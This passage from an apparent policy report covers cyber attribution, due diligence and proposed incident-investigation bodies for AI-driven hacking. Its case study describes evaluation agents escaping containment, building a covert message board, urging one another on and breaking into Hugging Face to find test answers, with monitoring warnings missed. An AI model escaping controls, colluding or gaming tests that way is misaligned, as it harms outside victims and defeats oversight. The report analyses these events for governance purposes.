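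Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how much human intent matters. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* says that attribution depends on identifiable human intent, so automated systems challenge its foundations. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) instead emphasises effects, causation and foreseeability. That view fits the existing rules better, since a state is already responsible for an officer who disobeys orders. A military that deploys an AI agent could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage, but each public incident weakens that argument.

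### The duty to stop attacks from one's own territory

A victim that can't prove who was behind an attack may still have a complaint against the country the attack came from. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. This duty, which lawyers call due diligence, requires reasonable efforts rather than success, and it depends on what the state knew and could do.

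States disagree about whether due diligence is legally binding online. France, Germany and Japan are among those that accept a legal obligation, while Israel, New Zealand, the UK and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law. In its statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, the UK argues that states would not have called the norm non-binding if they had already accepted a customary rule. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, reject this all-or-nothing debate because they think a patchwork of existing obligations already requires states to protect one another from online harm.

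Where states accept the duty, it can be useful well before anyone has identified the attacker. The Netherlands considers itself entitled to ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, whether or not a state is behind it. Austria thinks that a government aware of an attack must at least inform the victim. France would allow countermeasures, but not force, against a government that fails in its duty.

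AI makes it easier for a government to plead ignorance of attacks that use machines on its territory. Norway's position is that a government is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known malware than for missing something new and sophisticated, and AI agents can write new code for each attack. Victims can send the government evidence of the attack so that it can't deny knowing. Countries with many AI data centres might receive a lot of these reports, because an attack run through a hosted model also uses machines in the country that hosts it.

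### What AI hides and what it reveals

Investigators often recognise attackers by their habits, such as reused code, working hours and favourite tools. AI can erase these habits or give many attackers the same ones. Suppose that five groups are equally likely suspects, and that one of them names its files in a way that appears in 80% of its attacks and 5% of everyone else's. Finding those file names raises the probability that this group is responsible from 20% to 80%. If AI writes most of the code and the figures become 25% and 20%, the same clue raises it only to 24%. (These numbers are invented.)

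The sophistication of an attack also used to help identify the attacker, because only a few states could carry out the most complex ones. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption no longer holds when AI can provide instant expertise. AI also rewrites malicious code in ways that make an operation harder to detect. Legal scholars at a workshop described in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) still found no difference in kind that would put such attacks outside existing law.

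An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves a new kind of evidence with the company that runs it. The company can see the account, the times of use and the requests, which may reveal the attacker's targets and purpose. Anthropic reconstructed the 2025 espionage campaign from such evidence.

An account doesn't necessarily identify the person using it. The Paris Peace Forum describes middlemen who open large numbers of fraudulent accounts and resell access to them, so the records may lead only to a reseller. Police can still question the reseller or seize the customer list.

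This evidence is not available when the attacker uses an open-weight model, because the developer never sees the requests. If the attacker runs the model on rented machines, the cloud company may know who paid for them but usually does not see the requests either. The Paris Peace Forum reports that malicious activity is already moving towards open-weight models.

An attacker may sensibly choose a weaker model to gain this privacy. In the earlier example with improved defences, the attack had a 20% chance of success and a 50% chance of attribution, and the attacker could expect to lose 6. If an open-weight model lowers the chance of success to 15% and the chance of attribution to 20%, the attacker can expect to gain 15 − 2 − (0.2 × 0.4 × 120) = 3.4. Companies that host models will therefore tend to catch attackers who are careless or who need the best model.

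### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and the company could not tell whose system it was. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that autonomous agents had carried out the whole intrusion and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company didn't know whether the attacker had tricked a hosted model into helping or was running an open-weight one.

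The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because of the real attack code in them. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The privacy of this setup, which also protects attackers, kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the attack. It had been testing their hacking abilities by telling them to attack test software, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got around those controls and, without anyone telling them to attack another company, broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

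The agents had cheated mostly on tasks where they were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but they had improvised a message board. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198.

In a sense, the agents directed each other. One reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part. An investigator tracing the order would have found that no person had given it.

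OpenAI's finding that no human directed the attack is fairly credible, although the company had an obvious interest in reaching it. OpenAI had the fullest records, and it published embarrassing evidence about warnings it had missed. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

Nothing in either company's account suggests that a state was legally responsible. OpenAI is a private company, and neither account mentions any government instructing or controlling the test. If the agents had instead broken into another country's foreign ministry, that country could have asked Washington to help stop the attack, but it would have had little basis for accusing the US of carrying it out.

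### Whom a threat could have deterred

As in AISI's tests that July, there was no adversary to deter, but a penalty might have changed the decisions of people at OpenAI. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and gaining internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff then rebuilt the affected system, and testing resumed.

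OpenAI had also left these tests out of its programme for monitoring models' written reasoning. It later found that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A company that expected to pay for such break-ins would have had more reason to monitor its riskiest tests.

The main US computer-crime law is a poor basis for such a penalty because it requires intent. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* suggests negligence instead, since OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards in an environment that then failed to contain the models. This seems right, because the harm fell on a company that had no say in the test, and only OpenAI could have prevented the test from going ahead as it did.

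But a heavy penalty could also discourage companies from admitting what happened. Hugging Face learned from OpenAI whose models they were. If a company would owe $50 million for an attack and thinks there is a 10% chance of anyone tracing it, silence has an expected cost of $5 million, while confessing costs the full $50 million. To make confessing cheaper, a government would have to cut liability to under $5 million for companies that confess, or add a penalty of more than $450 million for those caught concealing an attack. Fear of a leak or of damage to its reputation might persuade the company to confess anyway, but a government shouldn't count on it.

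### Acting before the cause is known

If the victim had been a network of German hospitals, the government would have seen a fast, complex intrusion that exploited previously unknown flaws, and could easily have suspected a foreign state. Cameron wrote in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face spent five days believing it was under criminal attack, and that a government that spent five days believing a rival was attacking it might do something it would regret.

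Hugging Face handled the uncertainty well by taking steps that did not require knowing who was responsible. It closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also published what it knew and admitted that it could not identify the model. A government could likewise start with steps that do not depend on attribution and take stronger measures only as it learns more.

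| What the government can show | What it can reasonably do |
|---|---|
| Which machines are attacking | Contain the damage, keep the logs, ask the hosting company to disconnect the machines |
| Which country the machines are in | Notify that country's government and ask it to stop the attack |
| Which person or company ran the attack | Prosecute, sue or impose sanctions |
| Which state is legally responsible | Take countermeasures, or act in self-defence if the harm amounts to an armed attack |

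International law has no single standard of proof for these decisions. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that a more severe response needs stronger evidence. A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state may itself be breaking the law.

The victim's government should also ask the major AI companies early on to search their records. Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its models to the break-in until a day after an internal alert on 19 July. A direct request on 16 July might have produced an answer sooner, or it might have failed, because OpenAI had already missed several warnings. If every company found nothing, the attacker might still be using an open-weight model.

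If a government waits to respond, the attacker may take the delay for weakness. But the government can announce that it will respond once it has established the cause, and it can keep blocking the attack in the meantime. NATO's promise to respond at a time of its own choosing allows such a delay.

### Proposals for an independent attribution body

Governments often ask the public to trust accusations without seeing the evidence. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), in *Stateless Attribution*, a study for the think tank RAND, proposed a standing organisation of companies, researchers and other non-state members to investigate major cyberattacks. It would publish its findings, evidence and level of confidence, and leave any punishment to others.

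Davis and colleagues wanted to keep states out because governments often make accusations for political reasons and withhold evidence to protect their sources. Microsoft, which paid for the study, had earlier proposed an intergovernmental body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, noted that the reasoning for excluding states was the same as for keeping them out of internet governance. A member from a rival country could make the findings more persuasive in that country, but only if that member was free to disagree with its own government.

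The best evidence may be secret, and Davis and colleagues conceded that their organisation would sometimes be unable to reach a conclusion without government intelligence. Private investigators had solved many cases without it, as they pointed out, but those may have been the easier ones. An organisation that could name only careless attackers might still help deter them.

Governments don't have to publish their evidence. Chen and colleagues found no state that considers itself legally required to do so, though Russia has said that states should not make public accusations without technical evidence. Some evidence comes from breaking into a suspect's networks. The Chinese members of Chen's group thought that illegally obtained evidence should not support a public accusation. The European members thought that a correct accusation could stand, but that the accuser would have to answer separately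 for the break-in.

Political will may be the bigger obstacle. Shany and Schmitt observed in *An international attribution mechanism for hostile cyber operations* (2020) that states with strong cyber capabilities had little interest in creating an international attribution body because they believed they could manage attribution and deterrence themselves. Efrony, in *An International Attribution Mechanism*, blamed a vicious cycle in which states stay silent or ambiguous to preserve their own freedom to operate, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Smaller countries without large intelligence services would gain much more from such a body, but they probably couldn't make the major powers cooperate.

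Later replies mostly favoured improving the current system over replacing it. Eichensehr (2020) argued that an international body should supplement the many governments, companies and researchers who already attribute attacks, because several attributors are more likely to strengthen defences and deter attackers. This is persuasive as long as the attributors have separate evidence, since five organisations that all rely on one company's logs are little better than one. ORF America's *Background Paper No. 18* called on governments to publish clear evidence and reasons themselves. Participants in a workshop at the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center in Israel discussed states' growing use of joint attribution statements, which require no new institution.

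AI strengthens the case for RAND's proposal when attackers use hosted models, because the best evidence is in a company's records rather than an intelligence agency's files. But AI companies would be natural members of the organisation, and they would sometimes have to investigate themselves, as OpenAI would have in July. A company under investigation should have to hand over its records and take no part in the decision. There may be no such records for attacks with open-weight models, and the organisation would depend even more on secrets that governments don't want to share.

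## How states already coordinate on cyber-security

Several organisations already do some of the work that an attribution body or an AI safety board would do. Most deal with attacks and software flaws, and only the last two in this table deal mainly with AI models.

| Body | Members | Main work | What members must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes cyber agencies | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Shared intelligence, joint warnings | No public obligation |
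| NATO | 32 states | Consultation, help for an ally under attack | Treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all |
| EU crisis and response-team networks | 27 states | Managing incidents that cross borders | Make operators of essential services report serious incidents |
| FIRST | Hundreds of response teams in over 100 countries | Technical exchange | Nothing |
| UN Global Mechanism | Open to all UN members | Talks on state behaviour, a directory of contacts | Nothing (its norms are voluntary) |
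| Budapest Convention | About 80 states | Cybercrime laws and evidence | Criminalise hacking and help one another's investigations |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | Methods for testing models | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Sharing information on threats and model risks | Nothing by law (they share under a voluntary agreement) |

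### Warnings and crisis help among allies

The Five Eyes agencies exchange intelligence constantly and sometimes publish warnings together, as they did in June about frontier models. Other countries can join these warnings. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries signed a technical warning about the Chinese hackers behind Salt Typhoon. Agencies have to agree on the wording and remove anything secret before they publish a warning, so close allies usually learn more, and learn it sooner, than those who rely on the public version.

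Any NATO member that feels threatened can call for consultations under Article 4 of the founding treaty, but these don't oblige anyone to act. Since 2023, members have also been able to ask one another for technical help through a NATO scheme, though each remains responsible for its own networks. Major decisions need the agreement of all 32 governments, which is reasonable for deciding whether to retaliate but far too slow for deciding which server to disconnect during an attack.

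The EU has stricter rules. Under its NIS2 directive, a company that runs an essential service, such as a hospital or a power grid, must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. National response teams then share technical details through one network, while senior officials use another, EU-CyCLONe, to manage large crises. But these duties begin only once there is an incident, so European hospitals would have nothing to report if an AI company in California discovered that its model could break into their systems.

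Response teams elsewhere rely mostly on trust. Hundreds belong to FIRST, an association whose members share details of attacks and flaws, often quickly, but don't have to act on what they learn. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many victims had not installed it.

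### Diplomacy and police work

After years of temporary working groups, UN members agreed in 2025 on a permanent forum for information security, the Global Mechanism. States use it to discuss threats and the voluntary norms they accepted in 2015, such as not damaging one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

States have disagreed about how much attention UN cyber-security talks should give AI. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, they accepted in the last UN working group's final report that AI had made malicious activity easier. The EU and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority, but the US and Israel opposed going into detail because they considered it outside the mandate of both the group and its successor. The UN has also created a scientific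 panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, but both are consultative.

The UN's directory of contact points may be more useful in an emergency. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical expert whom other governments can reach during an incident, and the UN occasionally tests whether they answer. More than 100 states have joined since it opened in May 2024. If an unidentified AI agent attacked German hospitals from American servers, German officials would at least know whom to contact in Washington, but the American official would probably have to start by calling AI companies.

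The main treaty for criminal cases is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. Its parties keep contact points open day and night, and one party can ask another to preserve data before a company deletes it. Preservation matters in AI cases because developers don't keep their logs forever. Anthropic, for example, requires customer data from its Fable 5 model to be retained for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A formal request for evidence from abroad often takes months, so police would need to ask for preservation first.

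Russia and China never joined the Budapest Convention, but both signed a newer UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The US did not sign at the ceremony. Both treaties are about intentional crimes, so they offer little help when an AI agent breaks into a company without being told to, as happened to Hugging Face.

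### Institutes that test models

The institutes' network has ten members, which founded it in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, planned in its mission statement to work on research, testing, guidance and including more countries. Members might run joint tests or share the results of national ones, but only "as appropriate".

In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the group's name and replaced it with "measurement, evaluation and science". The UK became the coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the work fairly well. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guidance document, on choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. AISI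 expected them to turn to AI agents next (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

Common testing methods are useful because two institutes that test a model differently may disagree needlessly about how dangerous it is. But the network has no emergency role, and Chatham House noted that it is "not designed for political action". Its members' interests also differ. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that the American institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for better measurement.

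Some results are also too dangerous to share widely. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive material such as cyber datasets. That is sensible for publication, but a hospital needs to know about the specific flaw in its software, and guidance on test design doesn't include that information.

### What companies tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. Many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government.

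The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, described these arrangements to the US Congress in June 2026. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, argued that building on them would be "faster and more effective" than creating new institutions. He was probably right about speed, since security teams take years to learn to trust one another. But he also said that policymakers had been relatively unaware of AI's growing hacking ability, although the trend had been visible for several years. The Forum had existed for nearly three of those years, so either the companies weren't passing on the information or it wasn't reaching the right officials.

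The agreement also leaves out important developers, including xAI, Mistral and every Chinese company. Meserole himself warned about adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, copying its abilities without its safeguards. If the rival publishes the copy, criminals can use it freely, and the rival has no agreement to warn the Forum's members first.

Even members may hesitate to share what they know, because exchanging information with competitors can break antitrust law, and technical details may fall under export controls. Meserole asked the government for clear guidance on both. He also wanted companies to send fewer, more useful warnings, since officials can easily miss an important one among hundreds.

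### How the news about Claude Mythos Preview spread

In early 2026 Anthropic discovered that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when directed by a user. Anthropic says it briefed US officials before releasing the model to anyone, according to CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks*.

On 7 April the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, privately briefed the chief executives of five major banks, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic decided not to release its model publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 main partners, mostly US technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. AISI also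 received the model and published its test results that month.

CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, nine weeks after the bankers' briefing, and still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). CISA advises American hospitals and water companies, but it got full access well after JPMorgan Chase, one of the first partners.

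No law seems to have required Anthropic to tell any of these people. Someone who finds a flaw in another company's software normally reports it privately and gives the maker time to fix it, often 90 days, but this is a custom. The legal duties that do exist would have helped little:

- The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models on the European market to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. It is less clear what they owe the EU when they share a model with only a few dozen partners, and an ability discovered in a laboratory is not an incident.
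- California has required reports of critical safety incidents since January 2026, usually within 15 days. Large developers must also send the state periodic summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but a summary every few months is a slow way to raise an alarm.
- China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours since 2021. The rule applies to a product's maker, whoever finds the flaw. It gives the state early warning, and perhaps also a supply of unpatched flaws for its own hackers.

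Under a US executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The procedure is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system.

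The procedure could delay warnings to allies. An earlier draft had a longer review period, and AI companies worried that it might stop them from sharing models with allied countries' testers, according to The Washington Times (2026). The final version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If AISI counts as another trusted partner, a company that uses the full 30 days can't give AISI the model until that period ends. The government also helps choose the trusted partners.

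The order created a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the reports and decide which patches matter most. The Treasury and CISA are among the agencies that manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Officials also had a new platform built to receive reports, according to CyberScoop. The order gives foreign governments no role in the clearinghouse, although much of the software it examines will be used worldwide.

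### Which countries had to ask

As of 3 June, according to Chatham House, the US and British governments had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The EU had recently reported that it had been offered access, but only after talks with the company. Anthropic had also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. OpenAI had been quicker to offer the European Commission its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Most other governments and central banks had no access to either model.

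Anthropic had begun to widen access the day before. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners, including power, water and healthcare organisations, in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including India, Japan, Germany and Australia, according to Business Today (2026). None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America. Kenya and Singapore belong to the institutes' network but aren't on that partial list, so membership doesn't seem to have guaranteed a place.

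How much this inequality matters depends on the software. Anthropic chose partners whose code many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a ministry in Nairobi gets the patch too, so for widely used software, access for the right companies is more useful than access for every country.

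But no partner is likely to check the software that Kenya's tax office commissioned for itself. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access, at most about 0.1% of that number. Anthropic also expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Countries still waiting for access could therefore be attacked with such models before they had used one for defence.

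Chatham House thought middle powers could either align with the US or China or coordinate with one another. It preferred coordination, partly because aligning with either power wouldn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Washington showed this nine days later, on 12 June, when it banned foreign users from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and American customers lost access too.

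Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, which had a stake in the matter, considered the problem minor. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Some "trusted" American firms got Mythos back first, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and that the company restored global access to Fable 5.

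The restrictions had lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models, which would include Mythos Preview, stayed available.

### The Financial Stability Board's letter

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August it published a letter from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern that frontier AI raises for the financial system. He also wrote that many jurisdictions lack the protocols to manage the development, release and deployment of frontier models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

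Bailey wanted governments everywhere to prioritize safe and responsible release because the risks "will not respect national borders", as quoted in Roland's *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (2026). Banks in different countries often depend on the same few technology providers, so one provider's failure could stop many banks at once. According to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, Bailey told firms to prepare for such simultaneous disruption and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed.

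A two-page letter has little room to survey individual countries, so "many jurisdictions" is best read as an informed judgement. The Mythos case supports that judgement, since even the US, which is home to the company and heard first, took eight weeks after the bankers' briefing to order a procedure for such models.

The FSB can do little about this, because it coordinates financial regulators and has no authority over AI developers. Its members can press banks to patch faster, but the FSB (2026) warned in June that rushed patching could add to the problems. In the press release accompanying the letter, the FSB (2026) said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate.

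### What is missing and what already exists

In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Peace Forum, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) recommended checking whether existing cyber-security arrangements could be adapted before creating new ones. They expected AI to change the speed and number of attacks more than their nature, at least in the short term. Their recommendation is still good advice for dealing with attacks, but it helps less with unreleased models, because existing cyber bodies were not set up to find out what a private company's unfinished product could do.

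A new body would have to fill these gaps:

- No company has to tell several governments when an unreleased model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability. The American procedure is voluntary and involves one government.
- Governments have no common definition of that level. The NSA's threshold comes from classified tests, and the institutes' network works on how to test models rather than on which results should trigger a warning.
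- Only the developer and its home government decide which countries' defenders may use a restricted model, and how soon.
- Most countries belong to neither the Five Eyes nor the institutes' network, so they have no regular source of confidential warnings about models.
- A government under attack can't ask all the major AI companies at once whether their records match the attack. The UN directory connects it to other governments, and the Frontier Model Forum connects six companies to one another.
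- No international investigator has a right to see a company's records after an attack that nobody intended.
- Chinese developers have no established way to exchange warnings with Western ones. The US and China agreed in May to reopen government talks on AI safety, which had been paused since 2024, but talks between diplomats are a poor substitute for a technical channel.

It would only duplicate existing work if it did the following:

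- publish general security advice, which the Five Eyes and national agencies already do
- write guidance on how to test models, which is the institutes' main joint project
- pass technical details of ordinary attacks between national response teams
- negotiate norms of state behaviour, or write another general scientific report on AI
- collect evidence against criminals, where the Budapest Convention already gives police a procedure
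- decide on retaliation or sanctions, which NATO and EU governments will not hand over
- build another central store of unpatched flaws, which would overlap with Gold Eagle and give spies a second place to steal them from

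## A board that investigates incidents

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal that Australia's social services agency used. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). No international body could demand OpenAI's records, work out what had gone wrong and tell other governments, which is what an investigative board would do.

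### How accident investigation works

The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Its work has six steps:

1. Companies report. A US airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, and after some malfunctions that hurt nobody.
2. The investigator decides which cases to open. The NTSB covers every civil aviation accident but only selected road crashes.
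3. Investigators get the evidence. They travel to the site, read flight and maintenance records, and interview staff.
4. They look for causes and leave blame to others. US courts can't use the NTSB's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less to fear from cooperating.
5. They publish their findings and recommendations.
6. Someone follows up. The NTSB can't make rules, so the aviation regulator, the FAA, decides which recommendations to turn into requirements.

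Other dangerous industries have to report near misses. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the example of a Connecticut nuclear plant that filed a report in 2024 because a secondary containment barrier had not worked for eight hours. The plant showed no sign of a meltdown, but the barrier would have mattered if one had occurred.

Reforms that follow an investigation can fail to address its findings. According to Ortega, the FAA raised the minimum flying time for co-pilots from 190 hours to 1,500 after a Colgan Air flight crashed in 2009. Yet both pilots on that flight already had more than 1,500 hours, so inexperience was not the obvious problem.

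### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that the board was modeled on the NTSB. It was much weaker than the NTSB, however. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, companies had no duty to report incidents to it, and its members were officials and private experts with other jobs.

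The board completed three reviews. The first, in 2022, concerned a flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in products worldwide. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for at least a decade. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba had found the flaw, so the board also asked the Chinese government questions, only some of which it answered. The second review, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers who broke into large companies with simple tricks such as taking over employees' phone numbers.

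Biden had told the board to begin with SolarWinds, an attack in which Russian spies reached federal agencies through a routine software update. The board never reviewed the attack, and DHS later explained that others had already studied it closely. That may be true, but the case also involved the government's own failures, and an investigator that depends on a ministry will find such cases easier to skip.

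The third report, published in April 2024, was the most important. It covered an intrusion in which hackers linked to China stole a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul.

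Neither the board nor Microsoft could establish how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023 but later realised that it lacked evidence for this account. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it. In June 2024, Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem described in the report. The company also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

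So a board can achieve something just by asking questions, at least when the company sells a lot of software to the government. A company with less to lose might refuse to answer.

In 2023, DHS had asked Congress to give the board stronger powers. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have let the board issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, if two thirds of the voting federal members agreed. Private members would have had no vote on subpoenas. The power would not have applied to government bodies, so the board could have forced Microsoft, but not the Pentagon, to hand over documents. Congress did not pass the bill.

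The private members had conflicts of interest. Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety Review Board membership* records that Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, began a second term as deputy chair in May 2024. Google competes with Microsoft in email and cloud services. Another member, Dmitri Alperovitch, stood in for Adkins during the Microsoft review. Stepping aside deals with the direct conflict, but when a board relies on industry experts, the people who understand a case best may all work for the company under review or its rivals.

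The January 2025 dismissals cut short the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, which had targeted telecommunications companies, and the board never published a report on it. The official reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* noted that some observers had considered the board one of the few bright spots at CISA, the agency that supported it.

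Nobody had revived the old board by early December 2026, although a group of senators had asked DHS to re-establish it. In September Senator Ed Markey proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that would fix most of the old board's weaknesses. The Senate would confirm its five members for five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. The board would have its own technical staff and the power to subpoena witnesses. It would investigate near misses and would not assign fault.

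In November, members of both parties introduced another bill for a cyber and AI review board after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Neither bill is law. House Democrats themselves plan to investigate AI companies over autonomous hacks (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). But companies are unlikely to be as candid with politicians looking for someone to blame as they would be with a review board.

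### Ortega's three phases

A board that investigates AI incidents first needs to define an incident. Ortega, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposed that before releasing a frontier model, developers write a "national security case" setting out the evidence that the model poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that document. This definition is more precise than asking staff whether an event could plausibly lead to serious harm, which is roughly how the OECD defines an AI hazard.

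The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate any emergency response. After the danger had passed, the agency could investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to improve its security.

Ortega illustrates the three phases with an invented attack on an electricity grid:

- Preparation: A developer claims in its national security case that nobody can get around its model's safeguards. It then discovers that someone has used the model to write deceptive emails to grid employees, so the claim is in doubt.
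- Rapid response: The developer cuts off the attacker and calls the agency's emergency line six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the grid companies and passes the attacker's internet addresses to the police.
- Hardening defences: Twenty days later, the agency examines the attacker's requests and the model's answers. It finds a new trick that fooled the filter checking them. It then requires developers to test their models against similar tricks before release, and to cover this kind of attack in their national security cases.

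The example is a little too convenient, because the developer notices the attack before anyone is hurt. Ortega left open how hard developers should look for incidents. Ortega also conceded that the definition rewards developers for claiming as little as possible, and suggested that the agency could review each case and require developers to make certain broad claims.

A more serious gap is that the proposal covers only publicly released models. It would have excluded the most instructive AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Ortega noted that developers could write cases for internal use too, and the incident shows that they clearly should. The proposal also does not say who would report an attack that used an open-weight model.

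### Seven choices, and the one that matters most

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and identified seven choices that a designer has to make. The last column of the table applies these choices to a multinational board.

| Choice | Options | Reasonable answer for a multinational board |
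|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments | Developers and victims, to the board and their own governments |
| Kind of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security |
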